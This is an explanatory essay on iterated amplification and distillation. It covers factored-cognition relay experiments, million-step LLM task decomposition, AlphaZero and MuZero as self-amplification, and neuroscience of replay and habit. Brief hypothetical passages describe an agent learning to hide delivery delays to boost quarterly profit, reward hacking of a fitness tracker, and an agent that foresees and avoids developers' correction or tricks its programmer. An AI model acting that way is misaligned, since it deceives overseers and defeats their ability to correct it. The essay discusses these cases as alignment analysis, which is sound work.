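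Unlike f, many practical skills produce results that can eventually be checked. If the agent predicts that a customer will renew a contract in June, anyone can check in July. An expert's record is therefore a useful guide to their short-term predictions, even when they can't explain them. When a decision's effects take ten years to appear, the judge has to rely on reasons, and the expert can't give reasons for the part of the decision that rests on tacit knowledge.

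### Programming in ten-minute turns

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted concrete examples to argue over, and Christiano suggested running experiments. Ought (2018), a research non-profit, took up this work in a project on factored cognition. The strict form of factored cognition requires each piece of a problem to be self-contained, so someone working on part of a physics problem should not need to know that it is about physics.

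From September to November 2018, Ought tried a looser version with programmers. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle, using any notes and code left by earlier players, and then handed it over to someone who was new to it. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

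The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone. The players therefore spent about as long on many of the unsolved puzzles as one person would have needed, but only 25 of the 40 puzzles had chains of more than five players, so some received very little time. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that inexperienced players were probably less efficient when working in relay, and that practice might have helped.

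The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. They made substantial progress but never fixed one line of code that recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly. To find the error, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

One participant later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The work went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest. The phrase "primality test" was enough to hand over this task because programmers already know what it means, but nobody had such a phrase for a half-formed hunch about how to solve the puzzle.

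Unlike the team Christiano imagined, the relay had only a few players, who worked in a line and each saw the whole problem. In 2019 Ought ran experiments with its Mosaic software that arranged people in trees, with each user seeing only one subtask. Ought also moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. A tree in which each worker spends ten minutes and asks three subquestions would need more than 88,000 workers and almost 15,000 hours of work to reach ten levels below the first question. No affordable trial with people could come near the full size, so failures in small groups are weak evidence against the method.

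### A million steps without an error

Language models made much larger trials possible. In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. At the lowest of three levels of nesting, the model was right 66 per cent of the time when it worked through several steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. At the highest level, the figures were 17 per cent and 2 per cent. Splitting the problems helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly as the nesting deepened, because one wrong step made the final answer wrong.

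Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way to stop errors building up. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

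For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99, the system would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average without voting. Requiring a lead of k = 3 votes would give it a 34 per cent chance of completing all the moves without an error, and k = 4 would raise that to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain feasible. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because both tended to occur when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With k = 3 and a model that rarely made mistakes, MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

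The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model did not have to discover it. Meyerson and colleagues included the strategy to separate execution from what they call insight, meaning the creation of plans and ideas. They also began testing agents that propose their own ways to split a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, although multiplication also has a well-known procedure. They left open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or only one that nobody could find in a reasonable time.

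MAKER divided the job into tiny pieces, but each of the million calls also went to a complete language model that had already learned to read instructions and keep track of objects, so every worker had the whole skill. Yudkowsky's workers lack this advantage because they start the day knowing only arithmetic.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that a model can fail when it solves a puzzle one move at a time, even with the strategy in the prompt. They used Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini with one move per call, with one move per call plus voting, and with a method that sometimes looks several moves ahead.

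| n | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most of the moves were easy, but on a few of them o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, and it tended to make the same mistake. Voting then makes the error more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4, its chance of winning with k = 3 is only 23 per cent by the formula above. A worker who sees only the current position also cannot discover that an earlier move was wrong.

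Looking ahead helped because a bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later. When the first votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, then combined the results. Splitting still helped, since one move per call usually did better than writing the whole solution at once. The best pieces were larger than a single move and contained enough context for the model to correct itself.

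Different models had trouble with different moves, so a team of different models might have avoided some of the failures. Amplification uses copies of a single model, which share its blind spots. Forks of a persistent agent would also start with the blind spots it had when the developers copied it, though separate experience might gradually remove some of them.

### Tasks that come apart without a procedure

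Splitting has also helped with some tasks for which nobody has a complete procedure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. Analysts can study a company's sales and debts separately, and someone else can combine their findings.

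In PlanCraft, a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Each step limits what the player can do next, and the agents had to summarise what they knew in short messages. The fixed budget explains part of the loss, since tokens used for messages could not be used for planning. Christiano's imagined team is allowed to waste computation, so the result is stronger evidence against splitting as a way to save effort than against his claim about what an unlimited team could do.

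*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) measured how far tasks can be split when AI agents operate computer programs through the screen. It divided the total number of steps in a task by the number of steps in the longest chain that must happen in order. The ratio was about 2.2 for tasks that split well and close to 1 for serial ones. How the steps depended on each other mattered more than the kind of work. Shopping split easily, for example, because each worker could search a different store.

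Splitting a task may not help even when there is an exact standard of success. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. Dividing the work into subgoals clearly improved the results of Google's Gemini 3, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better as single agents working straight through. Dividing the work also made progress easier to follow, which is useful for oversight whichever version is faster.

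The successes therefore include tasks without an explicit procedure, but in those tasks the parts were largely independent and workers could report their results in a few words. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* describes some web searches that failed because the answer depended on what a page looked like and the coordinator could send its workers only text. A developer could fix that by letting the coordinator send images too. When the missing context is two years of an agent's experience, the closest equivalent to sending the image is using a fork of the agent as the worker.

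## AlphaZero as amplification within one agent

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It improves by searching through possible continuations from a position, then training its network to predict the move the search favors without searching. No human takes part in the search, and the same network guides it and learns from its results, so AlphaZero is a clear example of a learner that teaches itself.

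### One cycle of training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move and a prediction v of the game's result. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows an imagined line of play. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the running average for each move along the way. As the simulations continue, the search visits good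 moves more and more often. The moves' shares of the visits form a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's p.

AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

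The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. The third is a regularizer that penalizes large weights.

In this example with invented numbers, the player to move has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predicts a result of v = 0.2. The search tries A first, but after about a hundred simulations it finds a strong reply for the opponent, and most of the later simulations go to B. A gets 200 of the 800 visits, B gets 560 and C gets 40, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. AlphaZero plays B and eventually wins, so z = 1.

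The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, with natural logarithms, is −(0.25 log 0.6 + 0.70 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.1), or about 1.09. If training moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and v to 0.3, the two terms fall to 0.49 and 0.83. The network then gives B the highest probability before any search, so the next search can use more of its 800 simulations to explore what happens after B.

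For chess, this training took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, because the network directed AlphaZero's search towards promising moves.

### Search as the amplifier

In 2017, Christiano compared amplification with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Tree search has the role that the human and the copies of X had in the 2018 experiment. It runs the network hundreds of times and combines the outputs into a better result than any one of them. Updating the network towards π is the distillation step.

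| | AlphaZero | Amplification in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Network that gives p and v | Question-answering model X |
| Amplifier | Tree search that consults the network | H with several copies of X |
| Training target | Search probabilities π and result z | The team's answer |
| Source of the aim | Rules of the game | How H splits questions and combines replies |

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described the general method a few months before AlphaZero and called it expert iteration. The slow search is the expert and the fast network is the apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

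They measured both halves of the cycle in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A network trained on searches of 10,000 simulations won 87 of 162 games against that same search without looking ahead. Search guided by the network beat plain search in 97 per cent of games. Using the network made each search take twice as long, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent of games against the original.

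The training target also mattered. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, and another learned how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to scoring about 57 per cent against the first. It had learned which mistakes were serious and which moves were nearly as good as the best. The 2018 amplification experiment gave X no comparable information about alternative answers, because X was trained only on the team's final answer to each question.

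AlphaZero needs to know the rules to look ahead, whereas MuZero, which Byrnes uses as his comparison for brain-like AGI, learns a model to look ahead with. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes how MuZero was trained to turn its observations into an internal state and to predict how imagined actions would change that state. Training requires only that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities be accurate. The internal state need not resemble a board, so a human might find nothing in it that corresponds to a bishop. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's strength in all three board games.

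By the end of training, MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing the move its network rates highest without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests how far this goes by switching off search in different phases of MuZero's training and use. It scores the results on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

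When the program played without search, its median score across eight tasks was 46.7 if it had looked at most one step ahead in training, and 90.3 if it had trained with full search. Training with search had therefore given it most of the benefit of planning, except in Go and Acrobot (a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright), where it still needed to search as it played. Hamrick and colleagues also found that looking two steps ahead in training was enough for reasonable play even in Go. This fits the hope behind amplification that a teacher only slightly better than its student is good enough.

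### What keeps the cycle on course

The search produces one training target, π, and relies mostly on the network's own v to evaluate positions. The rules of the game produce the other, z.

Christiano's 2017 comparison blurred this difference by describing the amplifier as tree search plus playing out a game to see who wins. A LessWrong user called fig pointed out in *fig's shortform* that AlphaGo Zero's search plays no such games. When the search reaches a new position, it stops and uses the network's estimate of that position's value. The winner is known only when the real game ends, and that result then trains the value function. The correction matters for the comparison because thinking longer and finding out who won are separate steps.

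Suppose the network wrongly rates some lost positions as wins. The search will steer towards them, and training on π will make the network head for them more directly. AlphaZero will then lose those games, z will be −1, and v will fall. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, notes that search can correct some of these errors earlier, when positions further ahead turn out to have different values. He adds that if the value network rated positions arbitrarily, the program would become very good at reaching the positions it rated highly, regardless of who won the game.

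Yudkowsky asked what would happen to this cycle without any outside measure of success. He imagined a Go network that runs in a loop and gives somewhat better moves the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to predict the state that the first reaches after 100 passes. They then start the first network from that predicted state, run it for 200 more passes, and train the second network on the outcome. This could continue for many rounds, but if the first network stops getting better at some point, the second has nothing further to learn from it. Because training doesn't use the results of games, nothing would reveal that play had stopped improving or started to get worse.

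Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person had little time. Yudkowsky found it easier to believe that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would converge than that workers who last a day would.

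Christiano and colleagues say the main difference between their method and expert iteration is that theirs has no external objective, and they present the 2018 puzzles as evidence that training can work without one. But the halving rule for permutations is exact, so a team that followed it through every step would always get the right answer, while a person comparing transit systems has no such guarantee. Christiano's reply depends on whether human judgement improves with more thought, and the results from Go and the puzzles can't settle that.

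An outside objective also makes it easy to check whether learning has gone wrong. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new version of its network only if that version won more than 55 per cent of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. Developers of a persistent agent could make one fork before a month of learning and another after it, then compare them. But to judge which was better, they would need an outside standard for the agent's work, like the one the rules of Go provide for deciding who won a game.

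### What a persistent agent would learn from planning

A persistent agent could learn from its own planning much as MuZero does. Suppose the company-running agent is considering a contract with a penalty for late delivery, and it values signing at 4. It spends an hour imagining the next few months. In most of the futures it imagines, its engineers miss the deadline, so its new estimate is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on that estimate lowers the value of signing such a contract to 4 + 0.1 × (1 − 4) = 3.7. This training is a form of distillation, and after many such hours the agent will turn these contracts down without having to think them through.

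In that hour, however, the agent was estimating its future reward. If the developers reward it for quarterly profit, it has learned that penalties reduce profit. Another hour of planning could teach it that hiding a delay until the quarter ends is profitable, and this lesson would become a habit just as easily.

*The technical alignment problem* distinguishes between failures of outer and inner alignment in such an agent. Outer alignment means that the reward function gives high rewards when the agent does what its designers intended. Inner alignment means that the value function correctly predicts those rewards. AlphaZero's cycle improves inner alignment by bringing v closer to the results that the rules produce. It doesn't improve outer alignment, and in chess it doesn't need to, because winning is exactly what the designers wanted.

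Even the improvement in inner alignment would be less dependable for a persistent agent. AlphaZero finds out who won at the end of every game. MuZero's training target in Atari, where games are long, combines n steps of real reward u with the search's estimate ν of everything after them:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

If the company-running agent used this target with five months of real rewards and a discount of γ = 0.9 per month, its own estimate of the rewards after that would have a weight of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. On a ten-year project, the agent would spend a long time learning largely from its own estimates, much like Yudkowsky's Go network, before the results came in.

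More search does not always help. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents 625 simulations per move, well above the usual number, the median score was 4.7 points lower than normal, possibly because small errors in the learned model built up. They also replaced the usual search with one that tried every move in turn, including moves to which the policy gave a low probability. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. They suspect that the value function was unreliable for moves the agent rarely made. A persistent agent considering an unusual plan would also rely on its value function to judge actions it had rarely taken.

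### Putting human goals back in

A developer might try to restore amplification's other benefit by letting a person join the planning. The agent would ask the person which of several imagined futures was best, then train on their combined judgement. But suppose the person is a chess teacher who loves elegant draws, and whose judgements lead AlphaZero's search to value them at 0.5. The network would learn this preference from π and start playing for draws. Each draw would still end with z = 0, so training would pull v back towards 0, and the preference would not last unless someone changed how the game is scored.

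In 2017, Christiano proposed replacing tree search with a way of thinking longer that preserves the learner's good intentions. He said tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve them. His proposal could work for a learner whose only teacher is its own longer deliberation. A persistent agent also learns from reward, which would erode its good intentions wherever the two conflicted and reinforce them elsewhere. Under the analogy with AlphaZero, such an agent would therefore still gain ability from amplification, but it would have to get human goals through its reward function.

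Most later work on MuZero still uses a reward to define success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces MuZero's influence on methods that learn from less data or from recorded data alone, and on methods for environments with chance events or complicated actions. These methods extend the range of tasks on which search and learning can improve each other.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton propose changing the reward itself. They predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience, and suggest letting the user guide what counts as success. If a user asks for help with fitness, a neural network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust that network over time. This would let human goals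 shape the reward, which AlphaZero doesn't allow, and it would suit an agent that keeps learning.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may take this form, but he expects the plan to fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he observes that an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such misalignment. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by switching them off, editing the reward and trying again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, like the agent that planned to trick its programmer so it could keep trying to cure cancer.

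## Memory consolidation and imitation as substitutes for distillation

People often turn slow, effortful work into quick skill. A medical student diagnoses an illness by working through a checklist, and ten years later she recognises it at a glance. If a brain-like agent learned this way, its developers might not need to add a distillation step. The agent could take part in sessions with a human and several forks, and its ordinary learning would turn the slow reasoning in those sessions into quick skill.

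Besides making a model faster, distillation keeps the student separate from the team that teaches it, lets developers save and test a version of the student between rounds, and passes the human's judgements to the student through the team's answers. A substitute would have to do all of this.

### Fast and slow memory

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain learns at two speeds. The hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure. The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most complex thought, changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* explains that when learning is fast, new memories can disrupt or erase older ones. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates recent memories, which gradually trains the neocortex. Neuroscientists call this process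 systems consolidation.

*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model of consolidation with three parts. A "teacher", which stands for the environment, produces examples. A "notebook", which stands for the hippocampus, stores each example immediately. A "student", which stands for the neocortex, learns slowly from the examples that the notebook reactivates.

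In the main simulations, the notebook stored 100 examples and replayed them repeatedly. When the environment was perfectly predictable, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new cases. When the examples contained some noise, the predictions improved at first and then got worse, because the student had started to learn the noise. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops the transfer at the point where it would start to make predictions worse, which would explain why some memories always depend on the hippocampus. A learner could find that point by keeping about a tenth of its examples out of training and stopping when its errors on them began to rise.

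Consolidation could go wrong in the same way if it replaced distillation. Suppose the agent running the company attends 100 sessions in which a human and several forks decide how to handle complaints, and in a few sessions a fork misreads an invoice. With unlimited replay, the agent would learn these errors along with the policy. Testing the agent on ten held-out sessions would guard against these errors, but not against a mistake the team made in every session.

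The notebook also stores only what happened. Amplification needs a teacher whose answers are better than the student's, but replaying a poor decision does not improve it. Replay can produce something new only if it combines memories the learner has not yet put together.

### Changing a plan during rest

Dyna, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, combines memories in this way. Between actions, the program replays stored experiences and updates its value estimates as if the experiences were happening again. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), Momennejad, Otto and colleagues looked for a similar process in people.

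Their 24 participants played thieves looking for money in buildings. From a starting place, a participant went left or right, then chose between two cash registers. After learning where the most money was, they practised only the second choice. In half of the buildings, the amounts changed so that the other direction became the better first move. At the end, participants returned to the starting place and chose a direction four times, without learning the results.

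Participants had not returned to the starting place since the money moved, so they had to combine the new amounts with what they remembered about the route. Replay could do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Left used to lead to $30 and right to $10, so the thief values left at 30 and right at 10. The left room now pays $5 and the right room $40. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, replaying each move once changes the value of left to 30 + 0.5 × (5 − 30) = 17.5 and the value of right to 10 + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 25. The thief now prefers to go right, without having tried it again.

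To detect replay, Momennejad and colleagues marked the starting place with a face and the later rooms with scenes, or the other way round. They looked for activity typical of the starting place's category (face or scene) in brain scans from three 30-second rests. In buildings where the best first move had changed, participants with more of this activity switched their choice more (a correlation of 0.54). In buildings where it had not changed, the correlation was −0.13.

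This supports the Dyna account, but the evidence is correlational and comes from a small group. When Momennejad and colleagues analysed buildings with fixed and variable rewards separately, the correlation was significant only for those with variable rewards. Brain scans of this kind are also too slow to show whether people replayed the steps in order.

Replay may not exist mainly to update values. In another experiment, people learned six sequences of items and then found that one of the two possible end items brought a reward. After a rest, they preferred other sequences with the same ending, though they had no recent experience of reward in those sequences. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* simulates this experiment with a model in which the context of one memory brings back related memories. The model's preferences also shift after rest.

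According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, enough offline replay can achieve the same result as planning at the moment of choice. The learner falls back on simple trial and error when it has too little time for replay or is in a truly new situation.

A brain-like agent with this kind of replay would turn the results of planning into quick judgements, much as MuZero's network learns from the results of search. Its value function would learn from its own earlier estimates, so there would be no separate student. Developers could still copy the agent before and after a rest and compare the two copies' choices.

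Replay spreads whatever reward the agent received, whether or not that reward reflects the human's goals. It carried the new cash amounts back to the thief's first move, and it would have done the same with any other reward. Developers might choose which sessions the agent replays, perhaps favouring those with a careful human, but the agent would still learn from the reward it received in them.

### From deliberate action to habit

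Practice also changes how people choose. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) describes the usual distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. People perform a goal-directed action to get a certain result, and usually stop when they no longer want it. A habit develops through repetition in a stable setting and can continue after the result has lost its value.

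In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) trained 33 people for three days to feed cookies to two cartoon aliens. Giving a cookie to the alien that liked it earned gold or a diamond, each worth 100 points, and the other choice earned a coin worth 5. During the first two days, two of the four cookies appeared 3.5 times as often as the others. On the third day, the experimenters made the gold worthless, and later the diamond, so participants had to reverse some of their choices to earn the coin.

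Participants responded faster and more accurately to the common cookies during training, but when they had to reverse their choice, the extra practice slowed them down. The common cookies produced more brain activity in areas that handle touch and movement, while the rarer ones produced more in prefrontal areas involved in deliberate choice. A targeted search also found more activity for the common cookies in the posterior putamen, a region that earlier studies had linked to habit.

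But habits are hard to produce in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that failed to create them through repetition. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues warn that some apparent habits may be goal-directed actions whose outcome the experimenters did not fully devalue.

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that may explain some of the failures. One group practised pressing a key for each of four stimuli about 4,000 times over four days. Another group practised about 40 times. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. When participants had to answer quickly, the first group gave the old responses more often than the second. When they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did equally well.

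A habit resembles a distilled skill because it produces an answer without the steps that led to it. But if an agent's habits worked like those in Hardwick's experiment, they would influence it most when it had little time to think. An agent trained to check with a human before signing any contract might do so reliably when rushed. Given an hour to plan, it could work out whether checking still served its goals, and its value function would then determine whether it checked.

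### Watching the team at work

Developers might instead let the agent watch an amplified team and copy it. Language models can learn this way because, as *Foom & Doom 2* puts it, their initial training "magically transmutes observations into behavior".

Brains have no such direct connection. A person who watches someone speak learns to predict sounds and images, but to speak they must send commands to their own mouth, and watching doesn't show them those commands. On Byrnes's account, people imitate because they want to, and this desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

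Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream in a few minutes and that nobody objects. This is useful to an observer who already likes ice cream, but it gives no reason to want ice cream or to behave like Ahmed.

An agent that watched a team compare two transit designs could learn how the human divides the question, which construction firms underestimate their costs, and how much weight the human gives to shopkeepers who lose trade during the work. If the developers reward the agent for accurate forecasts, it has a reason to adopt the team's way of estimating costs, but no similar reason to start caring about the shopkeepers. Skills could therefore pass from the team to the agent much more easily than goals, although amplification is supposed to transmit both.

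Human childhood seems to contradict this. Children pick up accents, table manners and whole languages from the people around them, mostly without being rewarded. They even copy steps that do nothing. In experiments on this "over-imitation", young children who see an adult tap a transparent box before opening it often tap it too, while chimpanzees tend to skip the tap. People also absorb values by imitation, and cultures could hardly last otherwise.

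Byrnes agrees that people do this, but attributes it to innate drives to fit in and follow norms. An agent would have such drives only if someone put them in its reward function, and he considers writing that code an unsolved problem. The childhood evidence is compatible with his view, since a child who copies a useless tap may enjoy doing what adults do. That evidence also shows that a brain-like learner with the right drives can acquire a culture's values as well as its skills.

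Songbirds show how a reward for imitation can work. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which signal reward, respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the song does not change.

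An engineer could build something similar by having the agent remember the team's answer, try to produce its own, and receive more reward the closer its answer was to the team's. The agent would be a separate student, since the team would consist of a human and forks. The bird's switch between practice and performance might also be worth copying. The agent could learn from the team in practice sessions and keep that skill fixed while it worked, so developers would have a stable skill to test. The rest of the agent would continue to change.

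The bird only has to match the sound. The team's answer about the transit system also depends on reasons, and an agent could match the answer without adopting those reasons. Rewarding the agent's reasons would require a reward that depends on its thoughts.

### Giving an imitated human more time

In 2021, Byrnes suggested that successful imitation might make amplification unnecessary. Suppose developers could build an agent that closely reproduced one trustworthy person's thinking, including the social instincts behind that person's morality. The agent would learn as people do, so developers could leave it running and it would keep reading, thinking and discovering things, much as the person would with more time. If it ran a hundred times faster than a brain, it could do a century of study in a year. Byrnes also thought developers could give it more working memory or storage, at least up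 to a point, without corrupting its knowledge or motives.

This plan would not require dividing a problem among workers who each know very little, so tacit knowledge could stay intact. It would also avoid Yudkowsky's objection to using workers who last only a day.

Byrnes wanted the agent to reach the same conclusions as the person it imitated, and for the same reasons, because otherwise it would stop resembling them in unfamiliar situations. He thought this would require a brain-like design with human-like social instincts built in. He then wondered whether imitation added much, since engineers who could build such instincts might leave out jealousy and let the agent learn from there. Imitation could still help adjust details that the engineers had failed to work out.

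*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that copying a person's behaviour would not be enough to reproduce their ability to keep learning. In its example, a language-model-style network watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, and engineers then freeze the imitator's weights. Byrnes expects the imitator to play about as well as the program it watched, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves. To keep improving, its temporary activity would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they are after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning that happened during the month.

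A commenter challenged this with a small test. He trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, to imitate a standard method for learning which of several slot machines pays best. He trained it on 50 steps, and it kept learning successfully until step 100. This shows that the limit is a matter of degree, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, who accepts that networks can imitate short stretches of learning. Nobody has shown where the limit lies for large models.

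If Byrnes is right, the only way to get a century of someone's thinking is to run a learning algorithm like theirs for that long. The human's goals would be copied at the start, along with the rest of their character, and an overseer would have no later rounds in which to correct them. Byrnes imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a virtual world for 100 years, then opening it to find new fields of science and schools of philosophy. A mind that can found a new school of philosophy may also change its values. Developers could save a copy each year and compare them, but someone would still have to decide which changes were improvements and which were corruption.

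### Passing experience to a successor

Each model could also teach the next. In an online discussion with Byrnes, a commenter imagined a million copies of a future language model each gathering a week of experience, about 19,000 years in total. The company would then add the results to the next version's training data. The commenter compared this to human progress, in which each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start.

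This comes closest to distillation in its original form. The successor is a separate student, developers can keep the old version and test the new one before release, and people can choose which records to train on. If they choose cases where a copy admitted an error to a customer, the next language model will probably admit errors more often.

However, the records must be better than what the model would have written anyway. A model that trains on a very large, unselected sample of its own text learns nothing, because it already predicts that text as well as possible. If the sampling favours likely words, training makes the model's output less varied. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the developers generate text at a "temperature" of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A successor that learned this distribution perfectly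 would give the first word a probability of 0.69. Two more rounds would raise this to 0.84 and then 0.96, making the model more confident without any new evidence.

Byrnes considered a version in which the model thinks for a long time and its successor trains only on the model's conclusions. He thought this might work a little, but expected some of the conclusions to be wrong. Training would turn those errors into confident beliefs, which would lead to more errors. Another commenter answered that the copies could run experiments and have people review the results. That would help where an experiment or a competent reviewer can reveal a mistake, as in engineering, but would help less in predicting the long-term effects of an economic policy.

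The successor would also lose most of the company-running agent's tacit knowledge, which the records leave out. Developers could preserve it by starting the successor from the agent's weights, but then they would be continuing to train the same agent, which would still have any unwanted traits it had acquired. If the successor were brain-like, reading about its predecessors' honest behaviour would also only teach it how they had behaved.

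### Learning from a better-informed copy

Current machine methods make the teacher better than the student more simply, by giving the teacher extra information. In the continual-learning method of Shenfeld and colleagues, a model that has seen an expert's example teaches the same model without the example. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. The extra information is "privileged information", which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available during training but not afterwards. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes versions that show the teacher an error message or the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

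The gap between student and teacher is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the student's probability for a word v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the possible next words. If the student gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the better-informed teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.8 log 2 + 0.2 log ⅓, or about 0.33. When the student moves halfway, to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.08.

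Extra information does not always help. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, cites a study in which extra information made models that reason at length up to 17 per cent worse in relative terms, but helped models trained simply to follow instructions. According to the review, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise the solution instead of learning how to find it.

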